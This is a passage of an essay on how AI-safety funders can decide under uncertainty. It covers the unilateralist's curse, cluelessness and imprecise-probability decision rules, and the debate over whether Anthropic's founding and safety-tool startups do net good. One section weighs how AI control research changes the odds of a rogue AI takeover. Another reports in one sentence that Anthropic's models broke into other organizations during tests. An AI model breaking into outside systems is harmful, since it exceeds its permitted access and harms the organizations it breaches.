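Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone, or to block others alone, until the bias disappears. The following table compares some of the methods they discuss for doing this, for five funders with the same errors as before, when half of the proposals are worth +1 and half −1.

| Rule | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded | Average value per proposal |
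|---|---|---|---|
| Any one funder can approve | over 99.9% | 58% | 0.21 |
| All five must approve | 42% | 0.01% | 0.21 |
| One funder decides for everyone | 84% | 16% | 0.34 |
| Any one funder can approve, but only with an estimate above 1.1 | 95% | 9% | 0.43 |
| Majority vote | 97% | 3% | 0.47 |
| The funders average their estimates | 99% | 1% | 0.49 |

The two extreme rules are equally bad here, since one leads to funding too many harmful projects and the other to rejecting too many good ones. Letting any one person decide is better than either rule. In the paper's example, the tallest member of the group decides, which removes the bias toward acting or not acting but doesn't protect against that person's errors.

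Averaging the estimates works best because it uses all the information. But it also takes the most communication, and people often still disagree after sharing everything they know. Sharing is sometimes dangerous too, such as when a group is deciding whether to publish a dangerous discovery. A majority vote does almost as well and is easier, because people only have to say yes or no. It also limits the influence of one person with an extreme view.

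A higher threshold for acting requires no communication between funders. The idea comes from auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's worth, so sensible bidders offer less. Similarly, a funder should ask what a project is worth if everyone else who looked at it has turned it down. If the true values average zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and his co-authors calculate that each of two people should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1. This rule also suits bold projects, because one enthusiastic funder can go ahead without persuading the rest, provided that funder expects the benefit to be large and not just positive.

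Giving every funder a veto makes sense when nearly all proposals are bad or the possible harm is extreme. With the figures in the table, a veto does better than a majority vote only if fewer than about one in nineteen proposals is good. That could be true of proposals to publish methods for making weapons, but it is much less likely for ordinary grants, which somebody has usually screened before a committee sees them.

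All of these figures assume that the funders make independent mistakes. If the five make exactly the same errors, perhaps because they share friends and read the same arguments, they act like one person. A bad project then gets funded 16% of the time under either extreme rule or a majority vote, just as it would if one funder decided alone. Shared beliefs therefore weaken the unilateralist's curse, but they also make its best remedies less effective. A committee should probably look for members who would make different mistakes, even if some of them are slightly worse judges.

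The Long-Term Future Fund combines some of these rules. Its members vote on grants, and the grantmaker also described warning colleagues about possible harms. These warnings were more often about an applicant's conduct or integrity than about speeding up AI. A warning gives colleagues information that a vote alone would not, and they can still disagree with it.

### Whether the mavericks were right

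The most important objection, which the paper itself raises, is that many advances came from people who ignored what most of their contemporaries thought. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought that nobody should. If he had imagined a vote among those people and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. The paper admits that history does not clearly support conformity, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue for acting alone.

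Bostrom and his co-authors answer that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones. They add that societies used to suppress independent action so strongly that a bias toward it may have improved the balance. Ellsberg's case also depends on who votes. The public had a stake in the war, and many people outside the government might have wanted the papers published.

The first reply is hard to test, but the second gives a funder something to check. If people who want to do something unusual in AI safety already struggle to find support, making them wait for a majority would make the field more timid. If money is plentiful and any of a dozen funders will pay, funders have more reason for restraint. The answer also depends on whether a mistake can be undone. One enthusiastic funder with a high threshold should be enough for a fellowship that its organizers can close after one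 summer. But nobody can take back a dangerous method once it is released, so a researcher should first want agreement from most of the well-informed people who could have released it.

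## Choosing when no probability of harm can be defended

When people in the field give a 51% or 60% chance of doing net good, those figures are rough impressions, but a funder can still calculate with them. Some people think any such probability would be arbitrary, because they can list reasons why a project might help and reasons why it might backfire but don't know how to weigh them against each other. A funder in that position can't calculate a single expected value, and needs another way to choose between the safe grant and the bold one.

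### Even odds and no odds

*Ask Me Anything!* (MacAskill, 2019), a question-and-answer thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes an exchange about an imaginary job-seeker called Jane, who is deciding whether to join the AI safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. She is confident that speeding up AI would be bad, but she doesn't know whether taking the job would speed it up or slow it down. She can only put the probability of speeding it up between 40% and 60%.

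This is different from thinking the chances are exactly even. Suppose slowing AI down is worth 1 unit and speeding it up is worth −1. If Jane put the probability of each at 50%, the job's expected value would be zero, and any small extra benefit would make it worth taking. With her range, the expected value runs from −0.2 to 0.2. An extra benefit of 0.05 moves that to between −0.15 and 0.25, which still includes zero, so she still can't say whether the job is worth taking.

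*Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) distinguishes simple from complex cluelessness, and only the simple kind justifies equal probabilities. Greaves's example of the simple kind is helping an old lady across the road, which changes who is born, just as driving to the supermarket does. These effects do not fade with time. They don't cancel out either, because the sum of many independent good and bad effects tends to grow in size with the square root of their number. So nobody can know whether helping the lady will make the world better. But there is no more reason to think that helping leads to the better set of children than that walking past does. Greaves concludes that the two possibilities should get equal probability, so they add nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and walking past.

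Complex cluelessness arises when someone has specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects. Jane's work might make her employer's products more attractive and bring in investment. It might also lead the company to delay a dangerous release. These possibilities are not symmetric, so she has no reason to assume they are equally likely or equally large. Most harms that people fear from AI safety work involve this kind of uncertainty, including the effect of RLHF on the race between AI companies.

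*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. Even the simple cases depend on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favors none of them over the others. The principle works for a coin, but its answer can depend on how you divide up the possibilities. If you know only that a book's cover is a single color, the chance that it is red could be one half, because it is either red or not, or one in ten, because it could be any of ten colors.

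### Rules for a range

Someone with imprecise probabilities uses a range, or a set of probabilities, instead of one number. Suppose a funder can say only that the bold grant has a 2% to 15% chance of success and a 20% to 50% chance of harm, and that the safe grant has a 2% to 10% chance of harm and otherwise helps. For simplicity, assume that the chances can take any combination of values within these ranges. The bold grant's expected value is then between 2 − 5 = −3 and 15 − 2 = 13, and the safe grant's is between 0.80 and 0.96.

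| Rule | Safe grant | Bold grant | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | better at some probabilities | better at some probabilities | either |
| Best worst case | 0.80 | −3 | safe |
| Smallest possible regret | 12.2 | 3.96 | bold |
| Mix with 20% weight on the best case | 0.83 | 0.2 | safe |
| Mix with 50% weight on the best case | 0.88 | 5 | bold |

A funder who follows maximality rejects an option only if another has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. Neither grant beats the other across the whole range, so the funder may choose either. This rule reflects the limits of what the funder knows, but it often gives little guidance. The bold grant would have to be worth about 4 units more at every probability before the funder had to prefer it.

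Maximality still rules out keeping the money, because the safe grant is better than nothing at every probability. It can also rank some options whose ranges overlap. Suppose a cheap safeguard adds half a unit to the bold grant's value whatever the probabilities are. The grant's value then runs from −2.5 to 13.5 with the safeguard and from −3 to 13 without it, but the safer version is better at every probability, so a funder can know that the safeguard improves the grant without knowing whether the grant is net positive.

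The usual objection to maximality is that it permits a series of choices that leaves the funder worse off. A funder who has chosen the bold grant with the safeguard may swap it for the safe grant, and later swap the safe grant for the bold grant without the safeguard. Maximality allows both swaps because neither grant in each swap is better under every probability being considered, yet the funder ends up half a unit worse off than it started. The objection assumes that each choice should depend only on what can still happen. A funder who also considers what it gave up can refuse the second swap.

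A funder that judges each grant by its worst case will choose the safe one. This rule protects the funder against its own optimism, but it ignores how much good a project might do, so the choice would be the same if the bold grant's best case were 1,000 instead of 13. The rule also depends heavily on the most pessimistic estimates, which are hard to defend. Raising the lowest chance of success from 2% to 6% would lift the bold grant's worst case to 1 and reverse the decision. Of these rules, this one most clearly favors merely harmless work, because the worst case of such work can't be very bad.

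Regret is the difference between an option's expected value and that of the best option at the same probabilities. The safe grant's largest regret is 13 − 0.80 = 12.2, and the bold grant's is 0.96 + 3 = 3.96, so a funder who wants to keep regret small chooses the bold grant. This rule counts the good that a cautious funder gives up. Its weakness is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose a third grant is worth 12 when the bold grant is worth −3, and its value falls steadily to −20 as the bold grant's rises to 13. The bold grant's largest regret rises to 15, the safe grant's stays at 12.2 and the new grant's is 33. The funder would now choose the safe grant, although neither original grant has changed.

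A funder can also mix the best and worst cases. If the best case gets a share *a* of the weight, the grants score:

Safe grant: 0.80 + 0.16a

Bold grant: −3 + 16a

The bold grant scores higher when *a* is above about 24%. The mix uses both ends of the range and makes the funder's caution explicit, but it ignores the values in between. It also replaces a probability nobody can defend with a weight that may be no easier to defend.

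A funder could avoid these rules by averaging over the whole range, but that brings back the problem of the book's color. If every chance of success from 2% to 15% is equally likely, the average is 8.5%. With the chance of harm averaging 35%, the bold grant is worth 5. But the same range can also be written as one success in N attempts, with N between about 6.7 and 50. If every value of N is equally likely, the average chance of success is only about 4.6%, and the grant is worth about 1.1. A funder who knows nothing beyond the range has no obvious reason to prefer one average to the other.

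### The argument from unawareness

In these examples, the funder can at least list what might happen. In a series of posts in 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni argued that people who want to do good on the largest scale cannot even do that. Many consequences of their actions have not occurred to them, and others have occurred to them only as vague descriptions. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers an enormous number of different futures, some far worse than others. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, a forum post that shares its title with Greaves's paper, restates the argument roughly as follows:

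1. You have an impartial reason to prefer one action to another only if you have grounds to expect its total consequences, for everyone and for all time, to be better. More exactly, you must have grounds to expect that an idealized version of yourself, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If your understanding of the consequences is too coarse, you have no grounds to expect that this idealized self would rank the action above, below or level with the alternative.
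3. Because of unawareness, everyone's understanding of total consequences is that coarse, whichever two actions they compare.
4. So nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other.

On this view, impartial altruists should suspend judgement about which actions are better overall. DiGiovanni thinks honesty, compassion and care for particular people can still guide a choice, because their importance does not depend on how the universe turns out. He also accepts ordinary judgements about nearby effects. For example, you can be confident that a sandwich won't kill you, because you understand what eating one does and have plenty of experience of it.

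His main example from AI safety is control research, which aims to prevent AI systems from doing serious damage even if they have bad aims. He divides possible futures into four kinds and guesses how control research might change the probability and value of each. This table shows one pair of his guesses, which differ only in the value of a future shaped by benevolent humans.

| Future | Change in probability | Value, first guess | Value, second guess |
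|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI in control | −2 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans in control | +1 point | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans in control | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| **Net effect of the research** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

The second guess makes a future under rogue AI worth more than one under benevolent humans. Many people would reject that, though DiGiovanni does not rule it out, since the value of each future depends on what its rulers do with it. But the net effect can be negative without this assumption. With the other figures unchanged, the research does net harm whenever the benevolent future is worth less than about 1.42, because it lowers the probability of rogue AI by two percentage points and raises that of benevolent human rule by only one. Another pair of guesses varies the research's effect on the chance of a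 rogue takeover instead. If the research lowers that chance by half a percentage point, its net effect is +0.0005. If it raises the chance by the same amount, perhaps by speeding up AI, the net effect is −0.0045. The sign can therefore change within the ranges he chose, but the calculations don't establish that the ranges should be so wide, and he calls the numbers wild guesses.

Greaves and MacAskill think the ranges should be narrower. They doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they greatly underestimate how such efforts can backfire.

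### Whether the unknown effects cancel out

DiGiovanni rejects the simpler reply that, since nobody knows which way the unknown effects point, they should make no difference. DiGiovanni argues that learning about one of them changes what you should think about the rest. Suppose someone who campaigns for the welfare of AI systems realizes that public sympathy might help a dangerous AI take over. They should perhaps become more pessimistic about the effects they have not yet thought of, but it is hard to say how much more. Because the evidence points in several directions and its strength is unclear, DiGiovanni sees no reason to treat the unknown effects as exactly balanced.

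If most of the known considerations favor a project, one might expect most of the unknown ones to favor it too, unless people tend to find misleading ones. DiGiovanni thinks they might, because people notice ideas that interest them or circulate among their friends. The known considerations are therefore not a random sample, and nobody knows which way they are biased.

He also argues that people who try to improve the long-term future have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of what helps, and he expects them to discover more. One reader disputed this, recalling someone at a 2015 conference who already thought that MIRI had done net harm by drawing attention to powerful AI. If so, MIRI's supporters had misjudged a risk they could have known about. They would still have been wrong about the sign, but people can correct such mistakes by estimating known risks better.

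Another critic compared the problem to chess. A beginner may take a pawn without noticing that the move exposes a more valuable piece, and a stronger player may see a further reason why the move was good after all. But if such reversals become rare enough as analysis continues, players can grow confident in a move without having considered everything. The table shows how rare they need to be, using a simple model in which each new consideration has the same independent chance of reversing the verdict. It gives the probability that the final verdict will match today's.

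| Chance of reversal each time | After 1 more consideration | After 5 more | After 20 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 91% | 72% |
| 10% | 90% | 66% | 51% |
| 30% | 70% | 51% | 50% |

Someone who expects five more considerations, each with a 10% chance of reversing the verdict, can be about 66% confident in the current verdict, which is close to the more optimistic odds people give for safety work. DiGiovanni would ask how anyone could know how many considerations remain or how likely each is to reverse the verdict. That is a fair question about effects over millions of years. It is easier to answer for a bill or a piece of software, because people can look at how similar projects turned out.

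### Whether rounding loses information

In the exchange about Jane, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that if no part of her range deserves more weight than another, the job is worth zero on average only if the range is centered exactly on 50%. If her probability of speeding AI up ran from 42% to 62%, the average would be 52% and the job's value would be −0.04, which is a reason not to take it. Shulman also argued that replacing numbers with ranges leads to worse predictions and decisions, and he cited research on how much accuracy forecasters in international politics lose when they use coarser estimates. A forecaster who rounds 62% to "likely" loses information, and the losses add up when a question has many parts.

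Another critic, Gregory Lewis, defended best guesses about the long term by pointing to good forecasters, who do better than chance on complicated geopolitical questions without modeling every possible cause. He argued that similar judgement should be at least slightly better than nothing when comparing ways to do good.

DiGiovanni replies that anyone who says precise estimates lead to "better decisions" is assuming a standard for what counts as better. If the standard is average success over a set of past problems, someone must still explain why those problems are a good guide to this one. Forecasts about wars concern people reacting to familiar pressures, while the total effects of AI policy involve minds that don't yet exist. Skilled forecasters' estimates of the risk from AI also differ by several orders of magnitude, even after long debates.

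Rounding an estimate loses information only if the extra precision was informative. A forecaster can sensibly give a precise probability that Jane's employer will release a model within a year. Precision is useful there because the forecaster can later check the prediction against what happened. Such feedback can't show whether a release in 2028 rather than 2029 will make the next thousand years better. A funder could therefore require precise probabilities for the parts of a question that people can check, and keep a range for the rest.

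### Whether the nearest effects matter most

Some critics think actions can be compared because their expected effects shrink with time. One of them thought the expected difference between two actions becomes negligible after about a century, so the effects people can estimate would determine which action is better. Greaves's argument about births does not refute this. An action may affect who is born indefinitely far into the future, but those changes make no difference to expected value if they are a case of simple cluelessness.

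DiGiovanni answered that AI might soon make some features of the world permanent, such as who holds power. An action could then have a small chance of changing everything that follows, and it would be overconfident to treat that chance as negligible. The critic replied that any such change in probability would be astronomically small, and that a similar outcome would probably become permanent slightly later anyway.

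This reply is awkward for anyone who funds AI safety because of its effect on the distant future. They can't count the huge benefits of a good outcome and then dismiss equally distant harms as negligible. The reply works better for someone who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe from killing people alive today, because that person can ignore the next million years. They still have to judge whether a project lowers the risk over the next twenty years, which is hard but much closer to the questions forecasters know how to approach.

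### Whether learning is still worthwhile

If nobody can compare actions, it seems sensible to learn more, save money and wait. Knowledge and resources help with nearly every other aim, so they might be expected to help with this one too. One 2026 critic found it strange that even trying to become less clueless could be no better than doing something at random.

DiGiovanni agrees that research may lead people to better projects, but he sees possible harm here too. A donor who saves for later may inspire others to save money that they would have spent on something urgent and valuable. A researcher who studies one question may later choose a worse project because it comes to mind more easily. The benefits of learning are easier to see than the harms because people intend them, but he thinks that doesn't show the benefits are larger.

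The critic objected that learning works in broadly similar ways in many areas, and saw no reason why trying to do good impartially should be an exception. DiGiovanni would say that the scale is different, since people with more local aims don't have to account for what happens after superintelligent AI. This seems his least convincing answer, because the side effects he describes are small and ordinary, whereas in the control example he could point to a particular way the research could do great harm. He leaves some room for disagreement in his 2026 post, where he says that someone who accepts his first two premises but thinks saving resources avoids arbitrary judgements should save them instead of funding popular projects that depend on such judgements.

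A cautious funder could therefore put more money into research and pilots, provided that they produce useful results in time and do little harm. However, new evidence can widen a range rather than narrow it, for example by revealing a possible effect that nobody had considered.

### Acting as if there were no problem

A reader commenting on DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* asked why the argument should change anyone's behavior, since you might as well carry on with the action you already preferred. No other action is better if the argument is right, and your preferred action is still best if it is wrong.

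But if the argument is right, the action's value is unclear rather than zero. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the ordinary estimate for the bold grant is correct and the grant is worth 7. Otherwise, its value could be anywhere from −100 to 100. The combined value then ranges from 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 100 = −46.5 to 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 100 = 53.5, so the ordinary estimate does not determine the sign. If the unclear value ranged only from −5 to 5, the combined value would be between 1 and 6, and carrying on would be justified.

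The reader's reasoning also leaves out other values. Someone who is unsure whether an AI policy will help the distant future still has a good reason to stop pursuing it if getting it passed would require misleading people.

*A case for ignoring unawareness*, a 2026 essay, offers a different defense of carrying on. It argues that people can have reasons based on consequences to take an action even when it isn't better at every probability, and that they should prefer simple, robust arguments to complicated ones. That would favor "this test finds dangerous flaws" over a long story about how the test might change the balance of power in a later century. DiGiovanni accepts that each complicated story is less likely to be true. But there may be a great many, including ones nobody has thought of, and he sees no reason to assume their combined effect is small.

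### Setting aside what nobody can weigh

A funder who finds DiGiovanni's argument persuasive still has to do something with the money. One proposal, called bracketing, which DiGiovanni credits to Jesse Clifton, is to set aside the effects you are clueless about and act on the rest. Suppose a donation for malaria nets will save children's lives, but you have no idea how it will affect the distant future. The lives saved are a reason to give, and the distant effects, though not necessarily zero, give you no clear reason either way.

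In the exchange about Jane, a participant suggested a more precise version. Under it, you would choose one action over another if, over some period of time, it does more expected good at every probability in your range, and there is no period for which the reverse is true. The participant thought this was hard to justify in theory but matched how people think.

DiGiovanni's main objection is that the result depends on how the funder groups the effects. Taken as a whole, the bold grant might be worth anything from −3 to 13 units, so a funder might set it aside and choose the safe grant, which is clearly worth at least 0.80. But the funder could also consider the bold grant's successes and failures separately. Its expected good is between 2 and 15 units, which is more than the safe grant's at every probability, and its expected harm is between 2 and 5 units, which is also more. Both comparisons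 are clear, so there is nothing to set aside, and the rule gives no answer. Without a reason to prefer one grouping, the funder could end up choosing the one that gives the answer it wanted.

He also doubts that such a choice would have much moral force. The effects someone sets aside still matter and may matter far more than the rest.

Bracketing favors work with clear, foreseeable benefits, which is not the same as harmless work. Suppose a company's tool blocks fraud this year but might also strengthen an AI developer in ways that nobody can weigh. A funder who brackets would support the company because its tool blocks fraud, while one who judges by the worst case might refuse. Bracketing gives no reason to fund a paper that nobody will read, even though the paper is harmless. Applied consistently, bracketing may draw money away from AI safety altogether. DiGiovanni thinks that people who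 accept it should arguably give priority to causes with near-term benefits, and the effects of malaria nets are much easier to foresee than those of most AI safety grants.

### Good enough across the range

A funder can also use robust satisficing, a rule for decisions under deep uncertainty that the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad have examined. The funder sets a minimum acceptable result and chooses the option that reaches it under the widest range of plausible assumptions, rather than the option with the highest expected value. An engineer following the same rule might choose a flood barrier that copes with many possible climates over one that is ideal for the likeliest climate.

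The outcome depends on the minimum. The table shows how much of the range each grant covers if every chance of success and harm in that range counts equally.

| Minimum expected value | Safe grant | Bold grant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 85% |
| 2 | 0% | 73% |
| 5 | 0% | 50% |

Robust satisficing is less extreme than judging by the worst case, because a project can fail in a small part of the range without being ruled out. But measuring the range this way treats every part of it as equally likely, which the funder said it could not justify. Suppose the funder instead describes the bold grant as succeeding once in N attempts and counts every value of N equally. The bold grant then reaches a minimum of 2 in only 28% of the range, instead of 73%. It still beats the safe grant, which never reaches that minimum, but by a much smaller margin.

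DiGiovanni would also ask why a project that does well across the assumptions people have listed should do well across those they haven't. He raises this objection to Thorstad and Mogensen's related proposal to compare actions with simple rules instead of estimates of their total value. He argues that a rule gives an impartial reason for an action only if we have some grounds to think that the actions it favors tend to have good consequences. A funder can test a rule against past results if the aim is narrow, such as fewer successful attacks on AI systems over the next five years, but not if the aim is to improve the whole future.

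Whether robust satisficing favors merely harmless work therefore depends on the minimum the funder sets. A minimum of zero favors the safe grant and comes close to the "not net-negative" standard, although a project with no effect would do just as well. If the same money could reliably do 2 units of good elsewhere, a minimum of zero is too low, and the safe grant is no longer good enough.

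## Two contested bets: founding Anthropic and selling safety tools

The earlier examples gave the odds for the two grants, but nobody supplies them for a real company. People in AI safety have argued for years about the decision to found Anthropic, which builds some of the most advanced AI in the hope of making the whole industry safer, and about starting smaller companies that sell safety tools. Either could do a lot of good or backfire, but a failed toolmaker would probably do far less damage than a failed Anthropic.

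### The founders' case

Dario Amodei and six co-founders started Anthropic in 2021. They expected powerful AI to arrive whatever they did, but thought they could influence how carefully people built it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the plan a "Race to the Top". Anthropic would publish safety techniques for its rivals to adopt, attract good staff through responsible practices that rivals would then have to match, and tell the public in detail about the risks. He claims that a company run this way could make the total risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist. Anthropic's good behavior alone cannot establish this, because the claim also depends on what would have happened without Anthropic.

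Amodei's best example of the mechanism is hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

The founders knew that Anthropic might speed up AI development, which was the main danger. Amodei admits that a leading company has this effect, though it also does more to raise its rivals' standards, and he says Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years. The founders also had a warning in OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and added a profit-making arm in 2019. But in 2021 nobody could know how large a commercial race ChatGPT would set off.

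Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, gave perhaps the strongest defence of the company in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He disagrees with the common view that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would gladly slow down if the others did. He thinks too many developers either don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and that they would be delighted if Anthropic left, because they could hire more easily and would have a better chance of winning. Even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, he would expect only a slight slowdown. He would welcome the slowdown in itself, but thinks the world would lose more than it gained from their absence.

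In his view, the world would lose some safety work that only a competitive frontier company can do. Such a company can find protections cheap enough for its rivals to copy. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, are filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help. The company can also test rules that regulators might later impose on everyone, and report what the most advanced models can do.

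Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, a co-founder and its president. A bigger problem is that his argument is about leaving the race in 2025, when it was already crowded, whereas the founders were deciding in 2021 whether to enter it. Someone can agree that Anthropic's departure would now achieve little and still think its founding did harm, particularly if its success helped attract some of the competitors that would now welcome its departure.

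### The charge that it sped up the race

Anthropic's harshest critics say that founding another competitor shortened the time left for safety work, and that nothing the company did afterwards could make up for it. They give little weight to its safety research because they see no breakthrough in it large enough to justify the lost time. Their claim is very strong, and nobody has measured how much time was lost.

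Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a more limited criticism. He argues that Anthropic races to build superintelligence so that it can also lead on safety, which gives its rivals a reason to race on both. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate. He adds that Amodei himself admits a company can set an example from second place, though with less force. If second place offers most of the influence and causes much less acceleration, Anthropic should have aimed for second place.

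The harm from acceleration depends on how much the lost time would have reduced risk. Suppose Anthropic brought dangerous AI forward by three months, and each extra month of preparation would have reduced risk by 0.5 percentage points. Its safety work would then have to reduce risk by more than 1.5 points for the company to be net positive. If each month would have reduced risk by only 0.05 points, the threshold would be 0.15 points.

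Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But he thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

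If he is right, any speed-up in Anthropic's early years did little harm, because it removed months when researchers had only weak models to study, while a speed-up today would do a lot. His argument is therefore a better defence of founding Anthropic than of its present growth. Critics can reply that lawmakers lost those early months too, and that laws take years to pass however strong the models are.

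Anthropic also has much more influence on the pace of AI than it used to. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. He also concludes from its prospectus that its business plan centers on having AI build better AI. A month before Anthropic filed the prospectus, Amodei wrote that the industry must pursue AI that builds better AI very carefully, "if at all".

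One of Anthropic's early investors, who puts money into AI companies and spends the proceeds on AI safety, is still unsure whether the investment was net-positive. They did not think the world would obviously be better had they declined to invest, though they conceded that the difference might not have shown yet. A critic replied that venture capitalists would probably have provided the money anyway. If so, the money changed little, but an investment by a well-known safety donor is also an endorsement, and it can make the donor more reluctant to criticize the company later. The investor said that this had given them pause too.

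### Promises and delays in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy explains how the company will handle increasingly dangerous models. It used to include a pledge to pause if safeguards were not good enough. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the pledge with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that promises by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

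Kaplan's reasoning is the same as Karnofsky's, and it may well be correct. But the pledge was the kind of advance commitment that makes a right to stop valuable, because outsiders knew what would make the company pause. Anthropic can still pause, but it now decides when. In Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, Max Tegmark, a prominent campaigner for AI regulation, argues that companies helped create the problem Kaplan describes by stalling regulation for years. He thinks the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to make their voluntary commitments law.

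Anthropic has nevertheless accepted some losses alone. Early in 2026 it refused demands from the Pentagon, and the US defense secretary sanctioned it under two supply-chain laws, according to Askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Atlas Daily reports that Anthropic's app reached the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the refusal. This suggests that customers sometimes reward a company for holding to a principle despite penalties, but it does not show that any rival adopted the principle.

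In September, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes how Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made the same promise. This is the clearest evidence so far for the race to the top, because Anthropic's main rival publicly matched a specific and inconvenient commitment. But Mowshowitz finds that the companies have let evaluators in without giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

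At the end of November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. He said the company wanted time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from capabilities work to safety, security and compliance, but that smaller research projects continued.

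Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check Anthropic's delay because they never saw the original schedule. The blog accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also describes a longer delay, in which Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later said this had probably lost the company much of a lead of several months.

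Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay sets Anthropic back more when its rivals are so close, but it is also less useful to everyone else, because the rivals keep working. If a month's delay by every frontier company removed half a percentage point of risk, six weeks would remove about 0.7 points, and six weeks by one company would remove only part of that. The lead that Anthropic gave up with Mythos also supports its critics, because a company that is several months ahead has probably moved the frontier forward.

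### Who could stop Anthropic

Closing Anthropic today would not undo its effect on its competitors, so the founding is largely irreversible. But the people who control the company could still change what it does next. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects a majority of the board. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters that go to shareholders.

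The trust has less power than this suggests. The board has seven directors, and HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the trust elects only three directly. It nominates a fourth, who could break a tie, but it needs the agreement of a committee that the founders will probably control. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

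These rules protect the founders from investors who want more profit and less caution. They are much less useful if the founders are wrong about racing, as the critics believe. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice if that were true. Stopping has also become harder since the company raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November.

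### What would settle the question

To call Anthropic net positive, an observer would need to know how much later its rivals would have reached today's capabilities without it, which safety practices they adopted because of it, and whether those practices are good enough to matter. Karnofsky and the harshest critics disagree most about how much Anthropic sped up its rivals. Mowshowitz disagrees with Amodei mainly about whether the safety practices are adequate.

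Nobody seems to be measuring the first two. Embedded evaluators can check whether a company follows its own rules and report incidents, such as the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into other organizations, but they can't observe what would have happened without Anthropic. Some of Amodei's claims are testable. A researcher could ask other companies when they adopted a particular practice, whether they had lost job candidates over it, and what they had planned before. If most had planned the same thing anyway, the case for the race to the top would be much weaker.

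### The case for selling safety tools

A company can also sell safety tools without building frontier AI. Defenders of such companies, including the respondent in the March 2026 startup exchange, point first to the capital available from investors. Flapping Airplanes, a young AI company, raised $180 million in a single round, which is comparable to what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give in a year. But Flapping Airplanes is an AI research lab, so the round doesn't show how much investors would put into a safety company.

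The argument from distribution is better. A bank that doesn't worry about superintelligence can still buy a tool that monitors its AI systems. Once such a tool is on the market, a government can require companies to use something like it. Customers also provide feedback, because they will usually stop paying for a tool that plainly doesn't work, while a research program can go on for years without anyone using its results.

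That feedback is limited because customers pay to avoid their own losses. A bank will notice fraud, but it has little reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would fall mostly on other people. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup school Y Combinator, strongly supports the idea and runs a fund that invests in safety companies. But he accepts in *How profits can drive AI safety* that profit alone is unlikely to deal with the gravest dangers, such as misaligned systems that threaten human existence. So although revenue is good evidence that a tool solves its buyer's problem, it is weak evidence that the tool reduces the risk of disaster.

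### When a working tool does harm

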